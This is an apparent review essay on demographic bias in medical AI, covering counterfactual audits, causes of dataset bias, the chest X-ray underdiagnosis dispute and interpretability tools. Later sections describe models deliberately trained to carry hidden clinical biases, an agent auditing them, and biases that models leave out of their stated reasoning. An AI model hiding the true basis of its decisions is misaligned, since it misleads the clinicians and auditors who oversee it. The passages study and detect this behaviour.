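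Wang and colleagues prefer to give each of the five models a version with a different race, or none, and let them discuss it. When every model could read all the others' answers, this cut the gap by 67% to 94%. The measurements aren't quite comparable, though, because the original gap is between two final decisions and the new one is between two members of the same team.

### Do written cases predict behaviour on real records?

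Many audits use short, tidy cases written for the purpose. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* found bias in such cases, then changed the demographic labels in real, anonymised case reports. ChatGPT-4o's recommendations still shifted, with what the researchers call a bias rate of 90%. In other work, both written and real cases showed no bias. Young and Matthews cite a study by other researchers, who gave GPT-4 and Gemini 40 real pain cases in every combination of race and sex. Neither attribute affected the pain ratings or opioid recommendations, which matches Young and Matthews' own results on written cases.

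The triage audit allows a more direct comparison because it tested the same models on both real and handbook cases. The most stable models on the real cases were also the most stable on the handbook cases. But eight of the nine models kept their answers more often on the handbook cases. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, kept its answers 74% of the time on the handbook cases and 47% of the time on the real ones. Written cases may therefore be better for ranking models than for estimating how often a patient's background will change a model's answers in a hospital.

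One reason may be that textbook cases have clearer answers. Another difference is who decided the correct answers. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, which tested for bias on 205 real emergency cases, experts agreed on the answers for the curated cases, whereas nurses had assigned the real triage levels on the spot, perhaps with errors. Any errors wouldn't affect whether a model changes its answer, but they would make it harder to tell which answer was better.

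Even tests on real records usually change only an explicit label, but notes also convey a patient's background through names, addresses and the way clinicians write. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) tested the effect of clinicians' wording by adding stigmatising language to case notes, and all nine models recommended less intensive care. If clinicians write this way more often about some groups, a model could treat those groups worse without reacting to race. A test that changes only the word for race would miss this, because both versions would contain the same stigmatising language.

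## Once a disparity is found, can its cause in the data be identified?

A test can show that a model treats two groups differently without showing what in the training data caused the difference. Developers need to know the cause because different causes need different remedies, and the wrong remedy can do harm. For example, if doctors mislabelled a small group's records, giving those records more weight will reinforce the error.

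### Two histories of the same data

Suppose that hospital records show a disease in 100 of 1,000 patients from one group. At least two histories could have produced these records.

| | Doctors found every case | Doctors missed one case in five |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 125 |
| Labelled as diseased | 100 | 100 |
| Diseased but labelled healthy | 0 | 25 |
| True rate | 10% | 12.5% |
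| Recorded rate | 10% | 10% |

The recorded rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of cases that doctors label. The recorded rate of 10% here could therefore come from a true rate of 10% with every case labeled, 12.5% with 80% labeled, or 20% with half labeled. More records of the same kind would make the estimate of the recorded rate more precise, but they wouldn't separate the two factors. *Conceptualizing bias in EHR data* warns that underdiagnosis and poor access to insurance can distort how common a condition appears to be in vulnerable groups.

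Suppose a second group has a recorded rate of 12.5% and no missed cases. If doctors also found every case in the first group, its lower rate is real and the model should reflect it. Raising that group's risk estimates by a quarter would overstate its risk. But if doctors missed one case in five, the lower estimates are wrong, and the developer needs to find the 25 patients whose cases were missed and correct their labels.

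Images narrow down the possible causes of a disparity but don't identify which one is right. Suppose that among patients with a certain shadow on their X-rays, 72% have the disease label in the first group and 90% in the second. The true rate may be 90% in both groups, with doctors missing a fifth of the cases in the first (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72). Or the shadow may more often be harmless in the first group, perhaps because an old infection left scars. The images and labels fit both explanations.

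### Prevalence, presentation and annotation

Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, sort such explanations by how the data came about. They call a dataset unbiased if the features that reveal a patient's group add nothing to the prediction once the signs of disease are known:

P(Y | X_Z, X_A) = P(Y | X_Z),

where Y is the label, X_Z stands for the image features that the disease causes, and X_A for the features that reveal the group. The scanner mark described earlier breaks this rule, because it moves a borderline image from 50% to 80%. The researchers show that groups can break it by differing in how common the disease is (prevalence), how it looks (presentation) or how people label it (annotation).

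| Difference between groups | Example | Effect on the model | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Unequal access to skin clinics changes who appears in the data | Scores are too high or too low for a whole group where the difference is absent | Collect more data, rebalance the groups, or stop the model from using group features |
| Presentation | Clinics in one region refer patients for ultrasound later in the disease | Signs learned in one group mislead in the other | Collect better data; no general method is known |
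| Annotation | Software extracts labels from English reports more accurately than from Spanish ones | Similar images get different answers, and test scores become unreliable | Relabel all cases by one standard |

The remedies in the table apply only if the difference is unfair, and each kind of difference also has a legitimate form. Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people, breast cancer looks different in men and women because their breast tissue differs in density, and doctors deliberately consider age when they diagnose osteoporosis. Jones and colleagues recommend ordinary training in these cases because, for example, forcing a model to ignore age would make it worse at predicting Alzheimer's. Their rule of thumb is to imagine the model being used in an unbiased setting and ask whether the difference would still exist there.

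Developers can't answer that question from the data either. For each kind of difference, the researchers pair a fair example with an unfair one and argue that nobody could tell the two apart from the recorded data alone. Developers need to know how the hospital collected the data, and often need an ethicist's judgement. Real datasets may contain several differences at once, and the researchers knew of no imaging method that handles fair and unfair ones together.

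### A dispute over underdiagnosis

Researchers have disagreed about which of these differences explains a well-known result on chest X-rays. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained models on 707,626 images from the NIH, a Boston hospital (the MIMIC-CXR dataset) and Stanford Hospital (CheXpert). One label was "no finding", meaning the record showed none of the listed diseases. They defined a group's underdiagnosis rate as the share of its ill patients whom the model marked "no finding", with the same threshold for all patients.

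In the Boston data, this rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. It was often higher still for patients who belonged to two of these groups. But in the NIH data, the rate was highest in men and in patients over 80, though few patients were that old.

The researchers also checked how often the model marked healthy patients as ill. It generally did this less often in groups where it missed more ill patients. Random mistakes would have raised both error rates, so they concluded that only selective underdiagnosis could explain the pattern.

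Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that differences in age and disease rates could also produce the disparity. In the Stanford data, 7% to 9% of women over 40 had the "no finding" label, depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% of women under 40.

An invented example shows how such a difference can have this effect. Suppose that 8% of older patients and 20% of younger ones have no finding, and that an unclear type of image is four times as common in healthy patients as in ill ones at any age. By Bayes' rule, a patient with such an image has a 26% chance of being healthy if older and a 50% chance if younger. Suppose also that a model can tell age from the image and marks a patient "no finding" when the chance of being healthy is above 40%. It will mark all the younger patients with unclear images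 "no finding" and none of the older ones. It will miss a larger share of ill patients in the younger group than in the older one, and wrongly flag a smaller share of healthy patients, even though every label is correct. Chest X-rays reveal age. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, trained models that distinguished patients under 60 from older ones with AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.93 in the Stanford and Boston data.

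The critics' other main objection concerns the test labels. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had split each dataset at random, so the test labels shared any errors in the training labels. Such a test can favour a model that copies doctors' mistakes, and could make a fair model look biased. If the labels were correct, the model could not have learned underdiagnosis from them. The labels were also noisy, because software had extracted them from radiologists' reports. On the Stanford data, the software's "no finding" labels scored as low as 0.76 against radiologists' own labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

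This objection is strongest if doctors consistently overlook one appearance of the disease in a group. If they instead miss a fifth of the group's cases at random, a model that recognises the group will lower its estimates for everyone in it with signs of disease, including patients the doctors diagnosed. It will then miss some of those diagnosed patients, and a gap will appear even against the faulty labels. The published gap could therefore result either from underdiagnosis by doctors or from correct labels combined with different disease rates between groups.

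*Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (Mukherjee, Shen and Liu, 2022) was a second critique, published alongside the first. *Nature Medicine* also published a reply to both by the original authors, who had already addressed several of the disputed points in their 2021 paper. There they acknowledged that the labels came from clinical records and might contain the bias of past care, and they suggested that the disparities probably originated in the data. They also held that a group is worse off if a model misses more of its ill patients, even if this happens because the disease is less common in that group. They opposed separate thresholds for each group because these are hard to estimate for small groups, require knowing each patient's group, and can mean deliberately worsening results for some patients.

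These arguments support the study as a warning about harm, but they don't identify the cause. A hospital would need to know the cause to choose between adjusting the model and relabelling the images. Bernhardt and colleagues did not claim that the models were fair.

Researchers still use the disputed measure. *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* applied it to the Boston data, found a difference of about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40, and again called the difference underdiagnosis.

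### Does anatomy explain the gap between men and women?

A disease may also be harder to see in one group, whatever data the model is trained on. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) explains that the shadow of the breast on an X-ray can hide a cloudy patch in the lung or confuse even an experienced radiologist. This would be a difference in presentation, which rebalancing the data would not remove. Earlier research had seemed to support this explanation, because some models performed worse on women even when trained only on women.

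*Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2023) tested this explanation on the NIH and Stanford datasets. Some patients had more than 100 X-rays, so the researchers used only one per patient. They trained models on sets with 0%, 50% or 100% women, repeated this for ten random splits of the data, and tested each model on equal numbers of men and women.

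For collapsed lungs, the models did better on men in the NIH data, whatever the share of women in training, but better on women in the Stanford data. Breast tissue can't easily explain a gap that reverses between hospitals.

The researchers then cropped the lower two fifths from every image to remove the breasts. Performance fell slightly for both sexes, but the gap remained. Cropping also removed the lower part of the lungs, so the test did not isolate the effect of the breasts. In a more informative experiment, the researchers trained models on one dataset and tested them on another. Models for detecting collapsed lungs showed a large gap between men and women only when tested on NIH images, regardless of the training dataset. This suggests that something about the NIH test cases causes the gap, such as the choice of patients, the quality of the images or the labels.

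Weng and colleagues also found signs of labelling errors. When a patient had several X-rays, choosing one with a disease label led to much better test results than choosing one at random, especially in the NIH data. They suspect that many images labelled "no finding" show disease. One known cause is labelling software, which can treat "no change from previous" in a report as a sign of health.

The study rejected anatomy as the main cause in these two datasets but did not identify the actual cause. For collapsed lungs, Olesen and colleagues later found a likely candidate, the chest drains described earlier. The presence of a drain was linked to the models' predictions in both datasets.

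### Experiments with a planted cause

Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by inserting the cause themselves. In *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence*, Stanley, Souza and colleagues (2024) generated 2,002 artificial brain scans by deforming a standard brain. Each simulated person had their own brain shape, and about half also had a "disease", a slight deformation of one region.

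The researchers made three versions of every scan. One had no further changes, and in the other two they deformed a second region in 70% of the diseased brains and 30% of the healthy ones. This region was next to the diseased region in the "near" version and in the opposite half of the brain in the "far" version. Because the simulated people were otherwise identical, any change in the gap from one version to another had to come from the added deformation.

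The planted shortcut improved overall accuracy from 84.8% without the deformation to 87.7% in the near version and 86.8% in the far version. It also created large gaps between people with and without the deformation. The table shows these gaps in percentage points, relative to the version without the deformation.

| Training method | Near: sensitivity | Near: false-positive rate | Far: sensitivity | Far: false-positive rate |
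|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.1 | 20.3 | 17.4 | 11.9 |
| Reweighting | 0.4 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Unlearning | 12.2 | 15.5 | 4.6 | 3.6 |

Reweighting gives each image a weight based on its combination of disease and group, so that group membership no longer predicts disease. This almost eliminated the gaps. Unlearning trains the model so that its features no longer reveal the group. The model could then identify the group no better than chance, but much of the gap remained in the near version. Applying unlearning to scans without any planted deformation lowered accuracy from 84.8% to 79.3%, so a developer who treats a bias that isn't there risks making the model less accurate.

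They also tried training a separate model for each group. This nearly eliminated the gaps by their relative measure, but in the near version the actual difference in sensitivity was about 20 points both before and after. The gap remained because each model had learned its own group's disease rate (70% or 30%). In the version without the deformation, those rates were the only systematic difference between the groups, and separate models still differed by 23 points in sensitivity and 19 points in false-positive rate. A difference in prevalence was therefore enough to shift both error rates in the pattern that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had attributed to underdiagnosis, which supports Bernhardt and colleagues' argument.

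The planted deformations don't represent any real group of patients, and the team tested only one type of neural network. Real scans also have no unbiased version to compare them with.

Jones and Glocker report a similar experiment with wrong labels on real images. For each of 11 combinations of a dataset and a patient attribute, they relabelled a random quarter of the diseased patients in one group as healthy. They then trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the originals, and tested all of them against the original labels.

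The effect depended on how easily a model could recognise the group. Where a model could predict the group with an AUROC below 0.9, the wrong labels caused no significant loss of accuracy. Above that level, the mislabelled group's accuracy fell further as the group became easier to recognise. The researchers explain this with the formula

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, a) × p(a | x),

in which a model's prediction for an image x is an average of the predictions for each group a, weighted by how likely the patient is to belong to that group. Suppose that two groups are the same size and that an image gives a true 60% chance of disease. If doctors missed a quarter of cases in one group, the labels suggest 45% for that group and 60% for the other. A model that can't tell the groups apart will estimate 52.5% for everyone and, at a threshold of 50%, will still flag both patients. A model that recognises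 the group will estimate 45% and miss the patient from the mislabelled one.

The same labelling error can therefore produce a large gap in one dataset and none in another, so a developer who finds no gap can't conclude that the labels are correct. But the experiment assumes the original labels were correct, which Glocker and Jones had themselves questioned for the Stanford data.

### Did ClinicalBERT inherit its bias?

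Researchers ask whether a language model's bias came from its training text or from the model itself. In *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, Soetan (2026) examined ClinicalBERT, which developers made by further training an existing language model, BERT, on hospital notes from Boston. Soetan concludes that most of the bias measured came from the model.

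ClinicalBERT predicts a hidden word from the words around it. Soetan inserted descriptions such as "white male" or "black female" into 98 sentences from the notes and compared the probabilities the model gave to words such as "refused" and "agreed". For instance, the model gave "requested" and "agreed" lower probabilities for Black patients of either sex than for white men.

Soetan then counted how often each word appeared per 10,000 words in the notes about each racial group. It classed a result as a reflection of the data if the model and the notes differed from the white reference group in the same direction, and as amplification by the model if they differed in opposite directions. By this rule, 21 of 32 results (65.6%) were amplification, as were 80% of the results for Black patients.

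Soetan's rule doesn't measure amplification, because it applies that label when the model reverses the pattern in the notes. A model that amplified the pattern would exaggerate it in the same direction, which the rule would classify as reflection.

A reversal could still show that the model had departed from its data, but only if both sides of the comparison measured the same thing. Soetan grouped the notes by the race recorded in the hospital's database, whereas ClinicalBERT learned from the text of the notes. Notes about Black patients may often contain "requested" in sentences that never mention race, and the text would then give the model no basis for associating the word with race. A better baseline would be how often "requested" appears near "black male" in similar sentences. Soetan acknowledges that the word counts ignore context and that the inserted descriptions may be rare in the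 notes.

The associations could also come from BERT's earlier training on other text, which the audit didn't examine. Giving the same sentences to the original BERT would test this, but Soetan reports no such comparison.

The audit also lists 17 significant results but scores 32. One of the 17 compares white women with white men, so the racial word counts don't apply to it. Of the other 16, 13 contradict the published word rates, an even higher share than Soetan reports. But those rates appear to rest on very few words. Every rate for Asian patients is a multiple of 4.76 per 10,000, which is the rate for one occurrence in about 2,100 words. By the same reasoning, "agitated" appeared six times in the notes about Black patients, compared with 5.7 expected at the rate for white patients. Adding or removing one occurrence of the relevant word would reverse seven of the 13 contradictions.

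In the main table, the rate of "compliance" is higher in notes about Black patients than in notes about white patients (7.69 against 5.17), but in the appendix it is lower (6.43 against 8.21). Soetan also states that all 17 results remained significant after a correction for multiple testing. Under the method used, a result with a p-value of 0.050 could remain significant only if every test had been significant, and the audit reports at least two that were not.

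The audit suggests that naming a patient's race and sex changes ClinicalBERT's predictions, but it can't show where the change comes from. It therefore doesn't support Soetan's claim that rebalancing the training data is unlikely to be enough.

### Evidence that can separate the causes

Developers can sometimes identify a cause by collecting evidence that the original records don't contain. They could distinguish between the two histories at the start of this section by re-examining a random sample of the patients labelled healthy. If doctors missed one case in five, 25 of those 900 patients (2.8%) are ill. Checking about 100 of the 900 with a perfect test would give a 95% chance of finding at least one missed case.

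However, the test has to be very accurate. A test that wrongly flags 3% of healthy people would find about three apparent cases in 100 patients even if doctors had missed nobody. Applying the same test to the comparison group helps, because false alarms should be about equally common in both groups.

Asking experts to relabel the images can correct mistakes made by labelling software. It works less well if a disease looks different in one group and the experts learned to recognise it in another, since they may repeat the original error. An independent outcome, such as a biopsy, a blood test or a later illness, avoids this problem. The study of the cost-prediction algorithm used such outcomes. But an outcome is independent only if it doesn't depend on the same decisions as the label. Biopsy results, for example, exist only for patients whose doctors already suspected disease.

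Controlled resampling, the method used earlier to balance chest drains between men and women, can help show whether a difference in a recorded attribute, such as age or disease rate, is enough to explain a gap. It can't reveal wrong labels, because every selected patient keeps their original label. For example, if a group has a true disease rate of 12.5% but a recorded rate of 10%, it would already seem to match a fully diagnosed group with a rate of 10%.

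Counting the causes reported in published studies can't replace these checks. The systematic review *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* classified 38% of the instances of bias it found as data representation problems and 19% as labelling problems. It notes that these percentages show how often researchers reported each source, not how much each contributes to disparities.

Good documentation can sometimes reveal the cause with little effort. Sadeghsalehi (2025), in *A Dual-Use Framework for Clinical Gait Analysis*, trained models to recognise diseases from sensors on the head, back and feet. The model for hip osteoarthritis gave 71% of its weight to the right foot and almost none to the left, which makes little medical sense. The dataset's documentation lists 15 patients with disease in the right hip only and none with disease in the left hip only, which could explain the imbalance.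 A model for stroke also relied on the right foot, and Sadeghsalehi gives the same explanation. That explanation is less certain for stroke, because the documentation classifies those patients as right, left or ambidextrous, which sounds like a record of handedness rather than the side affected by the stroke.

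## Can looking inside a model reveal a bias?

A developer can read all of a model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, but a bias is not stored in any one place among them. This is because each training example slightly changes many weights, and each weight accumulates small changes from many examples.

The activity an input produces inside the model is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) explain in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* that several neurons (the units of a network) can respond to the same concept, and that one neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore often look for a concept in a weighted combination of many neurons, called a direction. But directions can overlap too. In a model that detects melanoma, the direction for the colours of a dangerous lesion may overlap with the one for skin tone,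 so removing one would damage the other.

Suppose that a patient's race moves a risk score by 0.10 through 200 neurons that contribute 0.0005 each. A developer who switched off one neuron at a time would conclude that none of them matters.

Some attributes are easier to locate than others. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, asked the language model OLMo-7B-Instruct to describe invented patients with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. The model made 98% of them female, compared with about 64% of patients in US studies. The researchers then ran the model on the sentence "The patient is Male", copied the activity from one middle layer, at least doubled its strength, and inserted it into the run that wrote the description, which made every patient male. Race was more spread out, across early and middle layers, and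 the same method changed it less reliably. Even for sex, locating the attribute did not locate the bias, because the bias also depends on how the rest of the network uses that attribute.

### Maps of what matters in an image

A saliency map colours each part of an image by how much it affects the model's score. The simplest kind shows, for each pixel, how much the score would change if that pixel were slightly brighter. Grad-CAM, which highlights larger regions, became a widely used tool for auditing medical imaging models, according to *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*.

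These maps have exposed real shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues used explanation tools of this kind to show what the COVID-19 models relied on. In *Mask of Truth*, maps showed that a model detected enlarged hearts partly from pacemakers. Other maps in that study highlighted the edges of the image for no apparent reason. The researchers also warn that a map may miss a shortcut that covers the whole image, such as a scanner's noise. Maps can also be ambiguous. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, they highlighted the lower lungs but also wires, tubes and annotations, without showing how many diagnoses depended on the equipment.

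In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help people detect a shortcut they don't suspect. They trained models on X-rays of hands and knees and planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in one category of images. Saliency maps highlighted the tag when a model relied on it, but they also tended to highlight it when a model ignored it. On a scale where 1 means that a map marks exactly the tag, maps for hand X-ray models that used the tag scored 0.65 to 0.81, and maps for models that didn't use it scored 0.46 to 0.61. The maps did not reliably reveal the blur.

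The team also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a model that recognises dog breeds, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). People who saw only the predictions of a model with a planted shortcut gave it a median rating of 4. Among people who had heard nothing about shortcuts, explanations lowered the median to 3, so they hesitated but did not reject the model. The median fell to 2 only among people who knew about the possible shortcuts and saw how strongly the model depended on each of a list of named concepts.

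### Searching for a concept by name

Developers who already have a few images with a suspected artefact can search for more. Pahde and colleagues train a simple classifier to separate the model's activity on images with the artefact from its activity on other images. This gives a direction h, and each new image then gets a score

s = h₁a₁ + h₂a₂ + … ,

where a₁, a₂ and so on are the activities of the neurons. A person checks the highest-scoring images and corrects their labels, and the developers recalculate the direction. The researchers used this method on skin photographs, images of the digestive tract, chest X-rays and heart recordings. They report finding artefacts in all four datasets, and the examples they show include rulers, plasters and pacemakers. This is a practical success, because it leads from a model's behaviour to the affected training images. It still needs a person to decide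 which patterns are artefacts and which are medicine.

That decision can be difficult. Suppose removing age from a model's features makes the model worse at detecting glaucoma, an eye disease that becomes more common with age. The model may have been treating older-looking eyes as diseased. But ageing and glaucoma change the same part of the eye, so removing age may have removed real signs of disease.

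Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, tries to separate these explanations by pairing each diseased patient with a healthy one of similar age and, where there are enough patients, the same sex. Within the pairs, age and sex no longer predict the label, so a classifier can't use them as a shortcut but can still use real signs of disease. Sharma retrains a simple classifier on the pairs, removes age and sex from the features, and measures how much more AUROC drops than it does when randomly reassigned ages and sexes are removed instead.

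Sharma applied the test to six models for eye photographs and chest X-rays, in 12 combinations of model and task. Before matching, removing age and sex lowered the AUROC in all 12, by up to 0.09. After matching, no drop exceeded 0.005, the smallest the test can detect, and Sharma concludes that the models were using shortcuts. This may be too confident, because the test can miss a real overlap between age and disease. When Sharma planted one in the features of one eye model, the drop for all patients grew from 0.022 to 0.081, but the drop after matching was only 0.004, so the test would have missed an overlap of that size in real data.

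### A feature for race in a language model

A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and to rebuild the original activity from that list. Researchers call the entries in the list features. Because few features are active at once, many correspond to something a person can name. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) found features for scan type, body part and patient demographics in medical image models, although nobody had labelled these for the autoencoder.

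In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) applied the method to the versions of Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion weights. They ran hospital discharge summaries through the models and looked for the features that best predicted whether a patient was Black or white. Only 4.3% of the summaries stated the patient's race. The features' existing names were of limited use. For example, one labelled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" responded to heart valve replacements. The researchers therefore generated new names from clinical text.

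The best single feature predicted race with an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one. It responded to "African American" and to conditions that are more common in Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. It also responded to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration. A tester who changed only the word for race in a record would not have discovered that the model links race with these things.

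Ahsan and Wallace tested whether the feature affects answers by steering, which means changing a model's internal activity while it runs. They turned the feature up and asked the models whether a patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Turning up a feature for white patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. The researchers had told the models to name the patient's race before answering, but none of the explanations that followed contained a term such as "Black" or "racial".

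This result shows that steering the feature can change an answer, but the change may not come from race alone. The feature also responds to gunshot wounds and fights with the police, so turning it up may raise the predicted risk of violence directly. Steering can also push a feature well beyond its usual level.

The researchers then tested whether switching the feature off would reduce bias. When they asked the models to invent patients with a given condition, switching it off worked better than telling the models to avoid stereotypes. The table shows the share of invented patients who were Black.

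| Condition | Model | No change | Instruction | Feature switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

The advantage disappeared on more realistic tasks. The models read notes about real patients and judged the risk of the same conditions, or decided whether a patient in a written case should receive pain relief. Stating that the patient was Black instead of white shifted the answers significantly in all five combinations of task and model. The largest shift, for fibroids, would turn a 50% chance of "yes" into about 62%. Switching off all the race-related features (seven in one model, nine in the other) removed about a tenth of that shift and had no effect in three of the five combinations. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race significantly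 reduced the shift in four of the five, but over-corrected in the cocaine task.

Ahsan and Wallace suspect that in complex tasks, a model's information about race is more dispersed and more entangled with clinical concepts. If so, a developer could not suppress that information without also damaging the model's medical knowledge. Both models are small and date from 2024, so larger ones may organise the information differently.

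### An audit of 163 models with planted biases

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, planted known biases in language models to test how well an audit could find them. "Model organism" is the researchers' term for a model deliberately trained to show a known behaviour. They trained versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to show one of three biases regardless of the clinical evidence: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients.

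For each bias, the training set contained 1,500 invented multiple-choice questions with the relevant kind of patient and 500 with a different kind. The biased option was correct in about half of the 1,500, so that the model would not simply learn to give wrong answers. The researchers trained the model only on final answers, without showing it how to reason. They varied the training method and settings to produce 603 candidate models and kept the 163 that showed the bias often enough with the relevant patients and rarely enough with others.

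An auditing agent, the language model Gemma 4 31B, then investigated each of the 163 models. It started with ten of the model's answers: three to questions that could trigger the bias, two to similar questions about a different kind of patient, and five to general medical questions. The researchers matched the three sets for accuracy so that the agent could not find the bias simply by studying the wrong answers. They told it that the model might or might not be biased, but not which bias to look for. The agent could write new cases, question the model for up to 15 turns and produce up to 40,000 tokens (pieces of words). Another language model scored the agent's conclusion from 1 to 5 against a description of the planted bias, and the researchers averaged the scores from three audits of each model.

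The agent was best at finding the race bias and worst at finding the age bias. The table compares this ranking with how often the models' written reasoning used each bias when they gave a biased answer.

| Planted bias | Models | Biased answers before training | Minimum required after training | Reasoning that used the bias | Auditor's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian, low dose | 61 | 26% | 60% | 79% | Highest |
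| Woman, rheumatoid arthritis | 59 | 4% | 75% | 44% | Middle |
| Young, aggressive treatment | 43 | 30% | 60% | 9% | Lowest |

When the agent had no internal tools, the correlation between these rates and its success was 0.79 across all the models. Much of that correlation comes from the contrast between three biases, so it is weaker evidence than 163 independent cases would provide. If the three groups were completely separated in this order, the rank correlation would be about 0.88 even with no link between reasoning and success within any group. The biases also differ in other ways that could make one harder to find. For example, "aggressive treatment" is a vaguer pattern than a single diagnosis.

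Running out of turns doesn't explain the failures. Without internal tools, the agent used an average of only 3.4 of its 15 turns, and it spent more turns on the age bias than on the other two.

The researchers also gave the agent one of three tools that used the model's internal activity. Each use took two turns. The first tool listed sparse autoencoder features. The second, called the Jacobian lens, listed words that the activity at each layer made more likely in the output. The third steered the model towards honesty, using the difference between its activity when told to be honest and when told to be untruthful.

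All three tools helped with the race bias. In one case, a model chose the lowest dose for a 35-year-old Asian man, and the lens produced "Asians" and "ethnicity" alongside "dosage", "minimal" and "smaller". The agent cited these words and identified underdosing, which it had missed without the lens. Its score rose from 3.44 to 4.44.

Steering lowered the average score on the age bias by 0.21 points. In the clearest example, the agent scored 3.11 without steering, because it had noticed that the model preferred aggressive treatment, but all three audits with steering scored 1.00, the lowest possible. One of the starting cases described a patient taking valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder. When steered towards honesty, the model wrongly claimed that the patient was taking lithium. The agent then suspected a link between bipolar disorder and lithium, spent the whole budget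 of one audit on that theory and never tested the effect of age.

### Biases that the reasoning leaves out

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that an audit most easily finds the biases that a model states in its reasoning. A doctor could notice many of those by reading the explanations. Biases that the model doesn't state, like the age bias, are harder to find. There is reason to expect more of them, because race was absent from every explanation in Ahsan and Wallace's steering experiment and in the earlier study of teams of models.

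*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) searches for such biases without looking inside the model being tested. Another language model reads 30 sample cases and proposes attributes that might affect the tested model's decisions. The method then adds each attribute to a case or removes it, as in a counterfactual test, and compares the decisions. It keeps attributes that shift decisions significantly but that the tested model gives as a reason in at most 30% of its explanations for changed decisions.

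Researchers tested this method on seven models that made decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. The method found known biases by gender and race as well as new ones, such as a preference for applicants who spoke Spanish. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, but it gave religion as a reason in only 12.4% of its explanations for changed decisions. The study did not include medical decisions. The method also depends on the first model proposing the right attribute, so it could still miss a bias that nobody would think of.

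The audit of planted biases was easier than a real one. The biases were narrow and strong, and each model chose the biased answer in at least 60% of test questions about the relevant patients. A natural bias might shift a decision by a few percentage points and appear only in combination with other details. The agent was told to look for a bias in clinical reasoning, and its starting evidence included questions that could trigger it. All 163 models were biased, so the results don't show how often the agent would report a bias in an unbiased model.

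Planting a bias can also change a model in other ways that affect the audit. Some training methods made the models worse at medicine or gave their reasoning an unusual style. The lens showed a larger number of relevant words in models with the race bias that kept more of their medical accuracy, but fewer in models with the gender bias that kept more of their general conversational ability. A tool's success on one set of planted biases may therefore partly reflect how the researchers trained the models.

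### From behaviour back to training examples

If developers could trace a biased answer to the examples that caused it, they could correct the data. The direct method is to remove one example, retrain the model and see whether the answer changes. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains that repeating this for every example is usually infeasible, so researchers estimate the result with influence functions, a method from classical statistics. The influence of training example j on a test case k is

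I = −∇L(k) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(j),

where L is the model's error on a case, ∇L is how fast that error changes as the weights change, and H describes how ∇L itself changes, averaged over the training set. A positive value means that giving example j more weight would increase the error on case k.

Suppose ten training patients look identical and all are ill, but two are labelled 0 (healthy) instead of 1 (ill). A model whose only weight is its score for such patients will learn a score of 0.8. If L is half the squared difference between score and label, then ∇L is the score minus the label and H is 1. For a new patient who is ill, ∇L is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. Each wrongly labelled example has an influence of −(−0.2) × 0.8 = +0.16, and each correctly labelled one has an influence of −(−0.2) × (−0.2) = −0.04. The two wrongly labelled examples have the largest influence, and removing one and retraining would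 raise the score to 8/9, or about 0.89.

H is much harder to work with in real models because it has a row and a column for every weight. For an image model with 11 million weights, H would have about 121 trillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

Influence functions have had limited clinical use. *A Framework for Interpretability in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2023) describes a study of liver tumour diagnosis that used them to measure which radiological features mattered most for a given lesion. In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) tested whether the method finds wrong labels. They first trained a model to distinguish handwritten fours from nines, after relabelling a fifth of the nines as fours. When they ranked examples by their average influence on the model's mistakes, one threshold flagged almost 90% of the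 wrong labels and only 0.4% of the correct ones.

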